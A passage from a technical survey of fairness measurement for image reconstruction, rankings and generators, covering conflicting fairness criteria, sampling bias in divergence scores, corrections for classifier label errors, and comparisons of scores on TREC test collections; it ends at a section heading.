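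Posterior sampling works for every grouping at once, because its reconstructions have the same distribution as the possible originals and so give any set of images the same probability. It is also the only method that does, because total variation distance equals the largest gap in probability over all sets of images. If no set has a gap, the distance is zero and the two distributions are identical.

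The method has a cost for minorities. Given the blur, the original and the reconstruction are two independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing. On average, as many cats come out as dogs as dogs come out as cats. Equal numbers of errors keep the overall shares right, but they are a larger fraction of a smaller group. This table shows Jalal and colleagues' results for pictures reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, using image generators trained on different mixes of cats and dogs:

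| Method and training mix | Cats reconstructed as dogs | Dogs reconstructed as cats |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE, 20% cats | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| PULSE, 80% cats | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) |
| Posterior sampling, 20% cats | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| Posterior sampling, 80% cats | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |
| Posterior sampling, 50% cats | 119 of 500 (24%) | 146 of 500 (29%) |

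PULSE almost never produced whichever species was rarer. Posterior sampling came much closer to proportional representation, but with 20% cats it still got over half of the cats wrong, compared with only an eighth of the dogs. Training on equal numbers of cats and dogs roughly equalises the error rates as well. Jalal and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups that don't overlap, some reweighting will equalise the error rates. But the designer has to choose the groups, and a different grouping would need different weights.

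Posterior sampling doesn't require anyone to choose groups, but it still depends on the choice of a reference population. The likelihood of each possible original depends on how common such people were in the training pictures. In the experiments with unequal mixes, the test pictures had the same mix of species as the training data. If a program's users differ from the people in its training data, the reconstructions will tend to lean towards the training mix, especially when the blurred picture reveals little.

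Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, object that these rules concern only which group an output belongs to. If the species were always recognizable in the blurred image, a program could satisfy every rule by returning the same dog for every dog and varied, realistic cats for the cats. They propose comparing the whole distribution of a group's reconstructions with that of its originals, and call a program fair when the divergence between the two is the same for every group.

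The version by Ohayon and colleagues has the same problem with majorities. If the reconstructions as a whole match the originals, a surplus of some kind of image in one group must be offset by a shortfall in the others. With groups of 80% and 20%, the minority's total variation distance must then be four times the majority's. The two distances can be equal only if both are zero, which the paper proves is impossible when the groups overlap more after blurring than before.

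### When merit-proportional exposure does worse than chance

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, found a conflict within rankings that doesn't involve groups. Their example has two users and two items, and each user sees only the top-ranked item. Item 1's relevance is 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second, and item 2's is 0.3 and 0.4. They define an item's impact as its exposure to each user times its relevance to that user, summed over both users. The items' total impact is also the rankings' value to users.

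| Policy | Exposure of items 1 and 2 | Impact on item 1 | Impact on item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 2.0, 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 1.3, 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Fair division | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The total relevance of the items is 1.3 and 0.7, so their shares of the two available top places, in proportion to merit, are also 1.3 and 0.7. The most useful way to deliver those shares gives item 2 all of its exposure from the second user, for an impact of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Its impact would be 0.35 in a random order and 0.42 in item 1's positions. Economists call an allocation envy-free if nobody would gain by taking someone else's share, so this allocation is not envy-free.

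The same thing can happen to items of equal merit. This matters because a supporter of merit-proportional exposure might accept the example above, since the rule is meant to give a less relevant item less exposure than a coin toss would. If the relevance values are instead 0.9 and 0.1 for item 1, and 0.6 and 0.4 for item 2, both items' values add up to 1.0, so each item should get one top place. The most useful arrangement shows item 1 to the first user and item 2 to the second. Item 2 then has an impact of 0.4, although a random order would give it 0.5 and item 1's place would give it 0.6. Equal exposure didn't protect item 2 because every viewer counts equally towards exposure, and item 2 got the viewer who was less interested in it.

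Similarly, *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal income if some items earn more than others from the same exposure.

Saito and Joachims also prove that the loss can grow with the size of the market. They construct a market with n users and n items in which all users rank the items in the same order. Under merit-proportional exposure, the least relevant item gets at most 4n/(n + 1)² of the impact it would have under a random order. With 100 users and 100 items, this is less than 4%. The top item in this market is a hundred times as relevant as the bottom one, so the theorem describes an extreme case and doesn't establish how common such losses are.

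Their alternative is to maximise the product of the items' impacts instead of the sum, a method from the economics of fair division known as Nash social welfare. An item with no impact would make the product zero, so the method gives every item some impact. In the original example, it gives each item one user. Both items have more impact than under a random order, and neither would gain by swapping.

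The method reduces the total value to users, which is 1.20 in the example, compared with 1.23 for merit-proportional exposure and 1.30 for the most relevant order. Items of equal merit may also get unequal exposure. In the example with two equally relevant items, the method gives item 1 a total exposure of 0.83 and item 2 a total of 1.17, to make up for item 2's less interested audience. The method's guarantees are exact only when users see just the top position. For longer lists, they are approximate and require every item to have several others with almost the same relevance to every user.

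In simulations with 100 users, 50 items and five visible positions, when popularity was most uneven, 40% of items lost more than a tenth of the impact they would have had in a random order under merit-proportional exposure. Fair division didn't substantially harm any item, but users lost more value as popularity became more uneven. Saito and Joachims also tested a version that gives more weight to items with higher merit. It reduced envy by over 40% compared with merit-proportional exposure, and users lost about 4% of value at most. But on a real dataset of tagged documents, this version produced more envy than merit-proportional exposure, with slightly more value for users.

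Fair division also relies on estimates of relevance. The method still worked when Saito and Joachims added random errors to these estimates, but they didn't test errors that consistently count against one group, which are more worrying.

Envy-freeness also favors one of the two usual references, depending on how impact is measured. If impact means exposure alone, an envy-free ranking must give every item equal exposure, whatever its relevance. If each item's impact is divided by its merit, envy-freeness becomes Biega and colleagues' merit-proportional standard. Saito and Joachims present fair division as a way to avoid choosing a formula that links exposure to merit, but their basic method assumes that all items start with equal claims.

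### Eleven scores and thirteen properties

Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven scores for ranked lists against thirteen properties that one might want from a group fairness score. They used proofs for some properties and simulated lists for others, always with one protected group and one other group. They didn't prove that no score could have all thirteen. This table covers four properties that matter when reading a score:

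| Score | Shows which group is behind | Has fixed limits | Same extremes for any list length | Same extremes for any group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rND, rRD and rKL | No | Yes | No | No |
| AWRF with JS divergence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Difference in average exposure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exposure ratio, DTR and DIR | Yes | No | No | No |
| Difference versions of DTR and DIR | Yes | No | No | No |
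| Pairwise statistical parity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three prefix scores and AWRF treat a surplus and a shortfall alike, so they don't show which group is disadvantaged. Schumacher and colleagues note that removing the absolute values from rND and rRD could fix this, but the two scores might then lose their fixed limits. A signed score also puts perfect fairness in the middle of the scale instead of at one end. This makes it less convenient for training, because a program that maximised the score would overshoot the fair point. An evaluator can avoid this problem by training on the size of the gap and reporting its sign separately.

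Scores for lists of different lengths aren't comparable, because the worst possible value changes with length. With logarithmic weights and two groups of equal size, the group at the top gets at most 64.5% of the exposure in a list of six people and 61.6% in a list of 100. The worst possible JS divergence from 50/50 therefore falls from 0.016 to 0.010, so a score of 0.010 is the worst possible for the long list but not for the short one.

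Group size has a larger effect, and it tends to hide harm to minorities. Take a list of 100 people, ten of them from a minority, with the groups' shares of the list as the reference. If all ten are at the bottom, they get 7.2% of the exposure, which is 2.8 points below their 10% share, because logarithmic weights are almost flat that far down. If all ten are at the top, they get 21.7%, which is 11.7 points above it. On Schumacher and colleagues' version of AWRF, where 1 is perfectly fair, the first list scores 0.998 and the second 0.981, so someone using this score to detect discrimination against a small group could easily miss the worst case.

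Pairwise statistical parity avoids these problems. Among all pairs of people from different groups, it is the fraction in which the protected group's member ranks higher minus the fraction in which that member ranks lower. Any list with the whole protected group at the bottom scores −1, whatever its length or group sizes. If group B is protected, A A A B B B scores −1 and A B A B A B scores −0.33. But swapping the first two people in a list of 100 changes the score as much as swapping the last two, so the score doesn't reflect most of what is known about attention. It also requires everyone in the population to be on the list.

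*Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) extends pairwise parity to continuous attributes such as age, so evaluators don't have to divide people into bands. Its fairness measure is 1 minus the absolute value of a rank correlation between position and age. The absolute value removes the sign, so evaluators need the correlation itself to see whether older or younger people are ranked lower.

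Another problem with merit-based scores is that they depend on the relevance scale. In the example with average relevance of 0.8 and 0.4, the reference for merit-proportional exposure is 67/33. If the site adds 1 to everyone's relevance, the order of the people doesn't change, but the averages become 1.8 and 1.4 and the reference becomes 56/44. A ranking that gives the more relevant group 60% of the exposure gives it too little under the first reference and too much under the second. When Schumacher and colleagues shifted the relevance scores of Wikipedia articles from the 2021 TREC task, the apparent advantage moved from one group to the other for two of the five queries they plotted. Many systems routinely rescale relevance, so an evaluator could change a verdict this way without noticing.

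Some scores can't reach their best value. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an example with four items in which the fairest possible recommendation has an inequity of amortized attention (IAA) of 0.2, although 0 is supposed to mean perfectly fair. This happens because attention and relevance fall at different rates down the list.

A score can fail a property in the study without being faulty. One of the thirteen properties requires the score to get worse whenever another member of the unprotected group is added to the bottom of the list. AWRF fails this test in an example where the protected group is 25% of the population and has 39% of the exposure. Adding the extra person lowers the protected group's share of exposure to 30%, which is closer to the target, so AWRF improves. That seems right if the aim is for exposure to match the population. The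 property suits a different aim, giving the protected group as much exposure as possible.

### Conditions that remove a conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, report ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who weren't rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as others to have a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for every race.

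For example, suppose the police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group, it flags 50 people and is wrong about 20 of them, or 40% of the 50 who are not rearrested. In the second, it flags 20 people and is wrong about eight, or 10% of the 80 who are not rearrested. The difference comes entirely from the base rates, the proportions of each group that the police rearrest.

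According to Mitchell and colleagues, the two sides' standards can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, apart from some degenerate cases. Demographic parity, which here means flagging the same proportion of each group, is compatible with equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or the tool is useless. A coin toss, for example, satisfies both because it ignores everything about the defendant.

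*Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) describes another conflict that depends on differences between groups. On a dating platform where AI agents contact people, contacting two groups at equal rates can conflict with giving them equal numbers of unwanted contacts per person. In a survey of 2,499 users, women were less willing than men to hear from such agents. If a platform contacts the most willing 10% of each group, the less willing group gets 1.69 times as many unwanted contacts per person. To equalise unwanted contacts, the platform would have to contact that group 0.70 times as often as the other. The conflict shrinks as the platform contacts more people, and at 50% these figures are 1.13 and 0.91. It disappears only if the people contacted are equally willing on average in both groups, so equal averages for the groups as a whole would not be enough.

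Randomization removes only some of the conflicts. It can give equally relevant people equal expected exposure, which no fixed list can do, but the evaluator has to average the exposure before computing the score. If a site picks at random between A A A B B B and B B B A A A with equal probability, its expected exposure has a JS divergence of zero from 50/50, but the average of the two lists' separate scores is 0.016. Averaging ratios can also make a fair ranking look unfair. With one person from each group in random order, the exposure ratio is 0.63 half of the time and 1.58 the other half, so it averages 1.11 although neither person has an advantage.

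Randomizing a ranking doesn't remove the conflict between two different reference distributions. The expected exposure of a random ranking is still a single distribution, so the bound at the start of this section applies to it. The proofs about reconstructed images also cover programs that choose their outputs at random.

| Conflict | Does randomization remove it? | Do equal base rates remove it? |
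|---|---|---|
| One list can't give equally relevant people equal exposure | Yes | No |
| Parity and merit-proportional exposure | No | Yes, if average relevance is equal |
| Equal error rates and proportional representation of images | No | Yes, for two groups of equal size |
| Equal error rates for a group and its subgroups | No | No |
| Equal false-alarm rates and equally accurate flags | No | Yes |
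| Equal contact and equal unwanted contact | No | Yes, if those contacted are equally willing |
| Merit-proportional exposure and freedom from envy | No | Not always |

Agreeing on a single reference removes the conflict between parity and merit-proportional exposure even when relevance differs, but the agreement has to be quite detailed. People who accept merit as the reference must still agree on a scale for measuring relevance, and those who accept equal error rates must agree on which groups to compare.

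## Errors from small samples and guessed group labels

Even when a system perfectly matches an agreed reference distribution, the divergence measured from a small sample is rarely zero. Suppose an image generator is equally likely to draw a chief executive as a woman or a man, and an evaluator generates 30 pictures. The chance of getting exactly 15 women is 14%. On average, the share of women will be 7.2 percentage points away from 50%, and about one set of 30 in ten will be at least as lopsided as 20 to 10.

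Chance imbalances in small samples don't cancel out, because a divergence can't be negative. A surplus of either women or men raises the score. Averaging the scores from a hundred prompts gives a steadier number, but one that is still too high.

### The upward bias of KL divergence

For KL divergence with the observed distribution first, a short calculation gives the approximate size of the error. Let p̂ᵢ be group i's share of a sample of n outputs. When the sample shares are close to the reference shares rᵢ,

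KL(p̂‖r) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − rᵢ)² / rᵢ

If the system matches the reference and its outputs are independent, the average of (p̂ᵢ − rᵢ)² is rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/n. Substituting this gives ½ Σ (1 − rᵢ)/n. The shares of the K categories add up to 1, so the average score of a perfectly fair system is about

(K − 1)/(2n) nats

(A nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) An unfair system's score is too high by about the same amount. KL against a fixed reference is a term whose sample estimate is correct on average, minus the sample's entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the same (K − 1)/(2n) as the amount by which a sample understates entropy.

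With 30 outputs, the formula gives 1/60, or 0.017 nats, for two categories and 9/60, or 0.15 nats, for ten. A two-group system would need a split of 77/23 to get a KL of 0.15, so a fair system with ten categories can look as bad as a seriously skewed one with two. This table gives the average scores of a perfectly fair system when the target is equal shares, calculated without the approximation for 30 outputs:

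| Score | 2 categories, 30 outputs | 10 categories, 30 outputs | 10 categories, 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, nats | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.015 |
| JS, bits | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| Total variation | 0.072 | 0.212 | 0.069 |

Ten times as many outputs reduce KL and JS about tenfold but total variation only about threefold.

Rescaling the score doesn't remove the problem. *T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, divides KL from equal shares by its maximum, ln K, to make attributes with different numbers of categories easier to compare. With 30 outputs, a perfectly fair generator would still score an average of 0.024 on a two-category attribute and 0.072 on a ten-category one.

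Sampling error matters most when scores are small. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* used 100 test pictures per prompt and found total variation distances below 0.1 for surnames such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. With 100 pictures, sampling error alone produces an average distance of 0.04 for a 50/50 target but under 0.02 for a 95/5 target. The amount of noise in a score below 0.1 therefore depends on the surname's census shares.

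### Where the approximation fails

The formula needs far more outputs than categories. With 1,000 intersectional groups and 30 outputs it predicts an average of 16.7 nats, although no score against 1,000 equal shares can exceed 6.9. A bound in *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), ln(1 + (K − 1)/n), holds for any sample size and gives 3.5 nats here. (Even the best possible set, with every output in a different group, would score about 3.5.)

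The Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts the expected bias, is reasonable when every category has plenty of outputs. Evaluators often don't know which categories a system can produce, so the version in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only those that appear in the sample. But two samples with the same number of occupied categories then get the same correction, however uneven they are. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) found this too crude for its purpose. The correction can also fail badly when there are few samples per category. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), it produced values as low as −3.2 bits for a related measure that can't be negative.

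*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) notes that the average error is infinite if the sample comes second in the KL formula. Even when the system is fair, a group with a 5% target share is missing from about one in five samples of 30, and each of those samples has an infinite score.

### Differences in performance between groups

Measures of unequal performance have the same problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of how much a model's accuracy, or another performance rate, varies between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the average deviation and the variance. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overestimated the true differences.

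In one simulated case, there are 100 groups of 50 people, and the model is right 80% of the time for every group. Chance alone makes the measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the best and worst groups will typically be almost 30 points apart. A model can therefore look more unequal by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance because its bias has an exact formula:

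average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' results

They estimate the last term and subtract it, replacing any negative result with zero. To calculate a confidence interval, they use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the measure. Resampling adds more noise, so they subtract a larger amount from each recalculated variance, which they call the double correction. When all groups performed equally, 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true value in 1,000 simulations, while double-corrected intervals contained it over 99% of the time. When the groups differed, the intervals contained the true value in 10–15% of runs with no correction, 60–68% with a single correction and 93–95% with the double correction.

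They also tested a model that predicts whether people in US census data earn over $50,000. Based on the uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners it identified appeared to differ by race and by age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, which is consistent with equal treatment but doesn't show it. In the test data, the smallest racial group made up 0.9% of people and the smallest age group 0.1%.

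The correction works only for the variance, not for the gap between the best and worst groups that many software tools report. It also fails for tiny groups. A group of one person has a measured accuracy of 0% or 100%, and the usual formula estimates a standard error of zero, so the correction subtracts nothing. Lum and colleagues note that many combinations of race and age band in this dataset contain just one person.

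*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of each group's disparity that lies beyond a confidence interval. This should prevent many false alarms, but a small group with a wide interval adds nothing to the score, even if the system treats it badly.

### Wrong labels

Larger samples don't fix wrong labels. Suppose 90% of a generator's pictures show men and 10% show women, and a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. Of all the pictures, 81% are men labeled as men and 1% are women labeled as men, so the measured split is 82/18. The measured distance from 50/50 is 32 percentage points instead of 40, which makes the system look fairer than it is.

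Label errors can also make a fair system look unfair. If the target is 80/20 and the generator matches it exactly, the same classifier's labels give a 74/26 split. If the target is 50/50 and the classifier is right for 95% of men but only 85% of women, it labels an evenly split set as 55% men and 45% women.

Teo and colleagues measured these errors by having crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. For StyleGAN2, one classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, but it estimated women's share at 61.0% when the true share was 64.2%. This 5% relative error is larger than some improvements that earlier papers reported for their fairness methods.

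Their correction, Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy for each group on pictures with known labels. Call these accuracies α₀ and α₁.
2. Generate several batches of pictures (they used 30 batches of 400), classify them, and find group 0's average share, m.
3. Estimate the true share as (m − (1 − α₁)) / (α₀ − (1 − α₁)). This removes the share of group 1 that the classifier puts in group 0, then allows for the members of group 0 that it misses.
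4. Calculate a 95% interval for m from the variation between batches, and put both ends through the same formula.

In the 82/18 example, step 3 gives (0.82 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90, the correct share. For StyleGAN2 it gives 63.8%. This table shows the average errors as percentages of the true share. The first four rows average over four classifiers, and the last averages over four prompts with one classifier:

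| Generator and attribute | Without correction | With CLEAM |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, gender | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| StyleGAN2, black hair | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| StyleSwin, gender | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| StyleSwin, black hair | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, gender | 5.8% | 0.4% |

These good results depend on knowing the classifier's accuracies. If the classifier in the 90/10 example were right 85% of the time, the measured share of men would be 78%, and a correction that assumed 90% accuracy would give 85% instead of the true 90%. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs, which worked well for their generators but might not for pictures in other styles. Their interval treats the accuracies as exact and sometimes misses the true share. They tested only attributes with two categories. The correction also magnifies sampling error, slightly for a good classifier but fivefold for one that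 is right 60% of the time.

Instead of estimating separate accuracies, the evaluator can label a random subset of outputs by hand, subtract the hand-labelled share from the classifier's share in that subset, and then subtract this difference from the classifier's share in the full set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for any sample size. Its precision depends mainly on the number of hand labels. In the 90/10 example, with 1,000 classified pictures and 100 hand labels, the 95% interval would extend about 6.5 points either way.

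Many audits check far fewer labels. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), one researcher checked 50 of 8,100 generated pictures and agreed with the classifier on 48 (96%), but the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 87%. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the main finding, that the classifier labelled 76.4% of the pictures as men. If the pictures were evenly split, the classifier would have had to label more than half of the women as men to reach that figure.

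*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests classifiers on 1,832 generated faces and takes the correct labels from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". This takes little effort, but it assumes that the generator drew what the prompt described, so the generator's errors are counted as the classifier's.

### Rankings with only some labels

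For rankings, evaluators may be able to buy correct labels for only a few items. Kırnap and colleagues choose items to label at random, giving those near the top of the list a higher probability of selection. They then weight each labelled item by one over that probability. An item with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, since it represents itself and about four similar items that the annotators didn't label.

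They compared this with choosing items uniformly at random and with a simpler "induced" method, which deletes unlabelled items and scores the shortened list. The test used 800 simulated ranking systems, 50 queries and 10% of the labels. In this table, order agreement is a correlation that equals 1 when the estimated scores put the systems in the correct order:

| Method | KL: typical error | KL: order agreement | Exposure: typical error | Exposure: order agreement |
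|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards the top | 0.030 | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 0.029 | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.71 |
| Induced | 0.113 | 0.57 | 0.141 | 0.56 |

Deleting unlabelled items is a bad idea because it consistently made scores too high. Sampling more from the top helped most with exposure, which depends heavily on the top ranks. It made little difference for KL, which here used only the groups' proportions in the top 30.

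Kırnap and colleagues call their estimates of fairness scores unbiased, but strictly only the estimated shares and exposures are. Squaring a noisy gap or taking its absolute value brings back the upward bias described above. Their plots suggest that the bias was small in these tests. The method also covers only two groups and assumes that the purchased labels are correct.

### Rankings with no labels

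*Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) estimates group shares when none of the ranked items has a label. Its simplest method uses the same formula as CLEAM. But a classifier's error rates may change with the query. For example, a classifier that identifies the gender of people in biographies might do much worse on articles returned by a search for medieval farming.

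Their solution is to run the same search on a separate, labelled collection and measure the classifier's errors on the articles it returns. They tested this with 97 queries and 6.5 million Wikipedia articles from the 2022 TREC task, using a labelled collection of 10,000 articles. The best version, KDEy, models the full range of probabilities that the classifier gives for each group, instead of only its final labels. This table shows the average error in rKL, the prefix score based on KL:

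| Method | Location | Gender | Age of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the classifier's labels | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.173 |
| Copy the shares from the labelled search results | 0.188 | 0.305 | 0.213 |
| KDEy | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.129 |

KDEy did best on all three attributes, though errors varied widely between queries. With only two groups, its advantage over simply counting labels was not statistically significant. PACC, a simpler correction for label errors, did worse than no correction on the age of the topic (0.285).

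Jaenich and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no intervals and point out that a labelled collection may be unrepresentative. On a job site, for example, labels might come from applicants who volunteer their gender or ethnicity, and the classifier may make different errors for those who don't.

### What a label stands for

All these corrections assume that there is a true label to recover, which for real people is usually how they describe themselves. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, call self-reported data the gold standard for race and ethnicity, and note that administrative records may instead come from a restricted list of options or from someone else's judgement. Some organisations, including Meta, use names and addresses to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group.

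A generated face's label can describe only how the person looks to a classifier or viewer, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* states that its labels represent perceived gender. People who identify with the same race can have very different skin tones, so a set of pictures can match a target for skin tone but miss one for race.

Comparing two kinds of labels can by itself create an apparent gap. Suppose 18% of a population identify as Hispanic, and a classifier labels a third of them as white. A representative set of photographs would then appear to contain only 12% Hispanic people. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* compares classifier labels with US census data, which rely largely on self-identification. It found that Stable Diffusion produced too few pictures classified as Hispanic for every type of prompt tested, and some of that shortfall could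 come from the mismatch in labels.

The right kind of label depends on the question. Perceived race makes sense for studying stereotypes in pictures, since viewers react to what they see. Self-identified race is better for measuring which applicants a job site shows to employers, although employers' prejudice may depend on the race they perceive.

When the error rates are unknown, Wastvedt and colleagues recommend calculating the result for a range of plausible ones. Their method is for medical prediction tools, but the idea is easy to apply to ranked and generated outputs. If a classifier labels 82% of people as men, and its accuracy is the same for both groups and between 85% and 95%, the true share of men could be anywhere from 86% to 96%.

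### What to report

A fairness score should be reported with an uncertainty interval and the number of outputs used to calculate it. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, include both in their proposed "Fairness Cards", along with the prompts, the labelling method and the treatment of refusals. An interval for a single set of prompts covers only sampling error, not how the score would change with different prompts. In their test, one language model's rate of stereotyped words exceeded 5% for all four demographic groups when it continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a human-resources memo.

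The report should also give the score that a perfectly aligned system would get, as Zheng and colleagues do for AP-Bench. The evaluator can find it by drawing random samples from the target, each the same size as the test sample, and scoring them. For ten equal categories and 30 outputs, a KL of 0.25 nats would not be unusual. The simulation can also include the classifier's errors. With the 80/20 target and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the simulated results would centre on 74/26, so the evaluator would know not to attribute that six-point difference to the generator.

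A correction like CLEAM needs error rates for each group, not just an overall accuracy, because errors that fall mainly on one group shift the shares differently from errors spread evenly. Zheng and colleagues checked their text labels against human judgements and report an average precision of 0.905 (the proportion of assigned labels that were right) and an average recall of 0.945 (the proportion of true labels found). These averages show that the labels are generally good, but they don't give the error rates for each group.

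Reports should give the share of outputs or items without a label alongside the score, because missing labels can make a list look perfectly fair. Raj and Ekstrand point out that the prefix scores, which start at the top ten, give the best possible result to any list with fewer than ten labelled items.

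## Experiments on ranking test collections

A test collection is a fixed set of documents and search queries, with labels that show which documents are relevant to each query. For fairness research, the labels also show which groups each document belongs to. Researchers can run many systems on the same collection and apply many scores to the results. If two scores disagree about which system is fairer, the difference must come from the scores, because everything else is the same.

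Experiments on test collections take few resources because they involve no users, but researchers must therefore assume how attention falls with rank. The labels are also incomplete. Researchers usually treat a document without a relevance label as irrelevant, so a useful document that nobody labelled counts against the system that found it.

### Comparing scores on real systems

Raj and Ekstrand applied fairness scores to four sets of results. The first came from GoodReads, a book review site, with women authors as the protected group. The other three came from TREC tasks on searching for scholarly papers, where the groups depended on the economic development of the authors' countries.

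| Data | Systems | Users or queries |
|---|---|---|
| GoodReads recommendations | 4 | 5,000 |
| TREC 2019, reordering a given list | 14 | 500 |
| TREC 2020, reordering a given list | 23 | 195 |
| TREC 2020, full search | 5 | 189 |

They compared how each pair of scores ordered the systems, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They found no consensus, and scores that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss and AWRF with equal shares as the target, whose correlation was positive in all four experiments and fairly high in three. They left out the prefix scores because those scores failed on missing labels and other edge cases.

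Some of the disagreement comes from the reference distribution. Women wrote about 8% of the GoodReads books whose authors' gender is known, and Raj and Ekstrand calculated AWRF both against the make-up of the full dataset and against equal shares. A system that gave women 20% of the exposure would be about 12 percentage points above their share of the dataset and 30 below an equal share. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because four systems make only six pairs, and swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67.

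Raj and Ekstrand later published a version with a sensitivity analysis, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022). The scores again disagreed frequently, but the most consistent agreement was now between AWRF and a score called FAIR. For each prefix of a list, FAIR takes the probability that random draws from the target would include no more protected people than the prefix does, then averages these probabilities. With a 50/50 target and group B protected, A A A B B B scores 0.39 and B B B A A A scores 0.90, where higher is fairer. AWRF gives those two lists the same score, so it should agree with FAIR mainly when the systems all under-expose the protected group. I expect that with different data, a different pair would again agree most consistently.

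### Sensitivity to the attention model

The sensitivity analysis varied the type of attention curve, its parameters and the list length. Changing the probability that users stop at each item affected almost every score. This fits the earlier calculation for A A A B B B, where raising that probability from 15% to 50% increased group A's share of exposure from 62% to 89%.

The realized utility ratio (Singh and Joachims's DIR, here on a logarithmic scale) was the most sensitive measure. It was strongly affected by the type of curve and user patience, and extremely affected by the stopping probability. The ratio needs relevant results from both groups, so if one group has only a few, a small change in their weights can change the ratio a lot. Expected exposure loss was also very sensitive to the type of curve. List length made no difference on the TREC data, but it affected FAIR and the ratio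 scores elsewhere.

The evidence on AWRF is mixed. The 2022 comparison favours it for single lists, partly because of how it responds to design choices. But in a talk on the same work, Raj and Ekstrand describe AWRF and the expected-exposure scores as significantly sensitive to parameter changes, and inequity of amortized attention as comparatively robust. That robustness isn't necessarily an advantage, because the recommendation algorithms in the talk barely differed on most scores, and a score may have been stable only because there was little difference to detect.

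### Simulations with a known bias

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, found much more agreement, but under narrower conditions. They considered only scores that ignore relevance, and they assumed a simple kind of bias in which a single number from 0 to 1 sets the protected group's advantage. Under this assumption, the chance of finding a member of that group steadily rises or steadily falls from the top of the list to the bottom.

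Under these assumptions, they prove that rND, rRD, rKL, the difference in average exposure and the pairwise score all reach zero at the same point, where the advantage equals the group's share of the list. They also prove that the first four rise and fall together as the advantage changes, so reducing one reduces the others. These results depend heavily on the assumption of a steady trend. In the earlier example with the list A B B B A A, which has no such trend, exposure and NDKL disagreed about which order was fairer.

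Kuhlman and colleagues then generated random rankings in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the candidates. They averaged ten runs at each level of advantage and rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. When a 20% minority was at a total disadvantage, rND, rKL and the exposure score were only around 0.5, while the pairwise score reached its maximum of 1. Like AWRF in the earlier example, the other scores reach their maximum when the minority fills the top of the list. The scores therefore all indicated unfairness, but to very different degrees. Kuhlman and colleagues recommend the pairwise score for measuring bias against a minority.

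They tested the steady-trend assumption on American football rankings, in which about 90 experts picked the ten best quarterbacks in each of 15 weeks. The groups were the league's two conferences. The data were compatible with a steady trend in ten weeks but not in five. Passing means only that the data didn't clearly contradict the assumption, so even in this fairly simple setting the theorem may not apply much of the time.

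### Results from the TREC task

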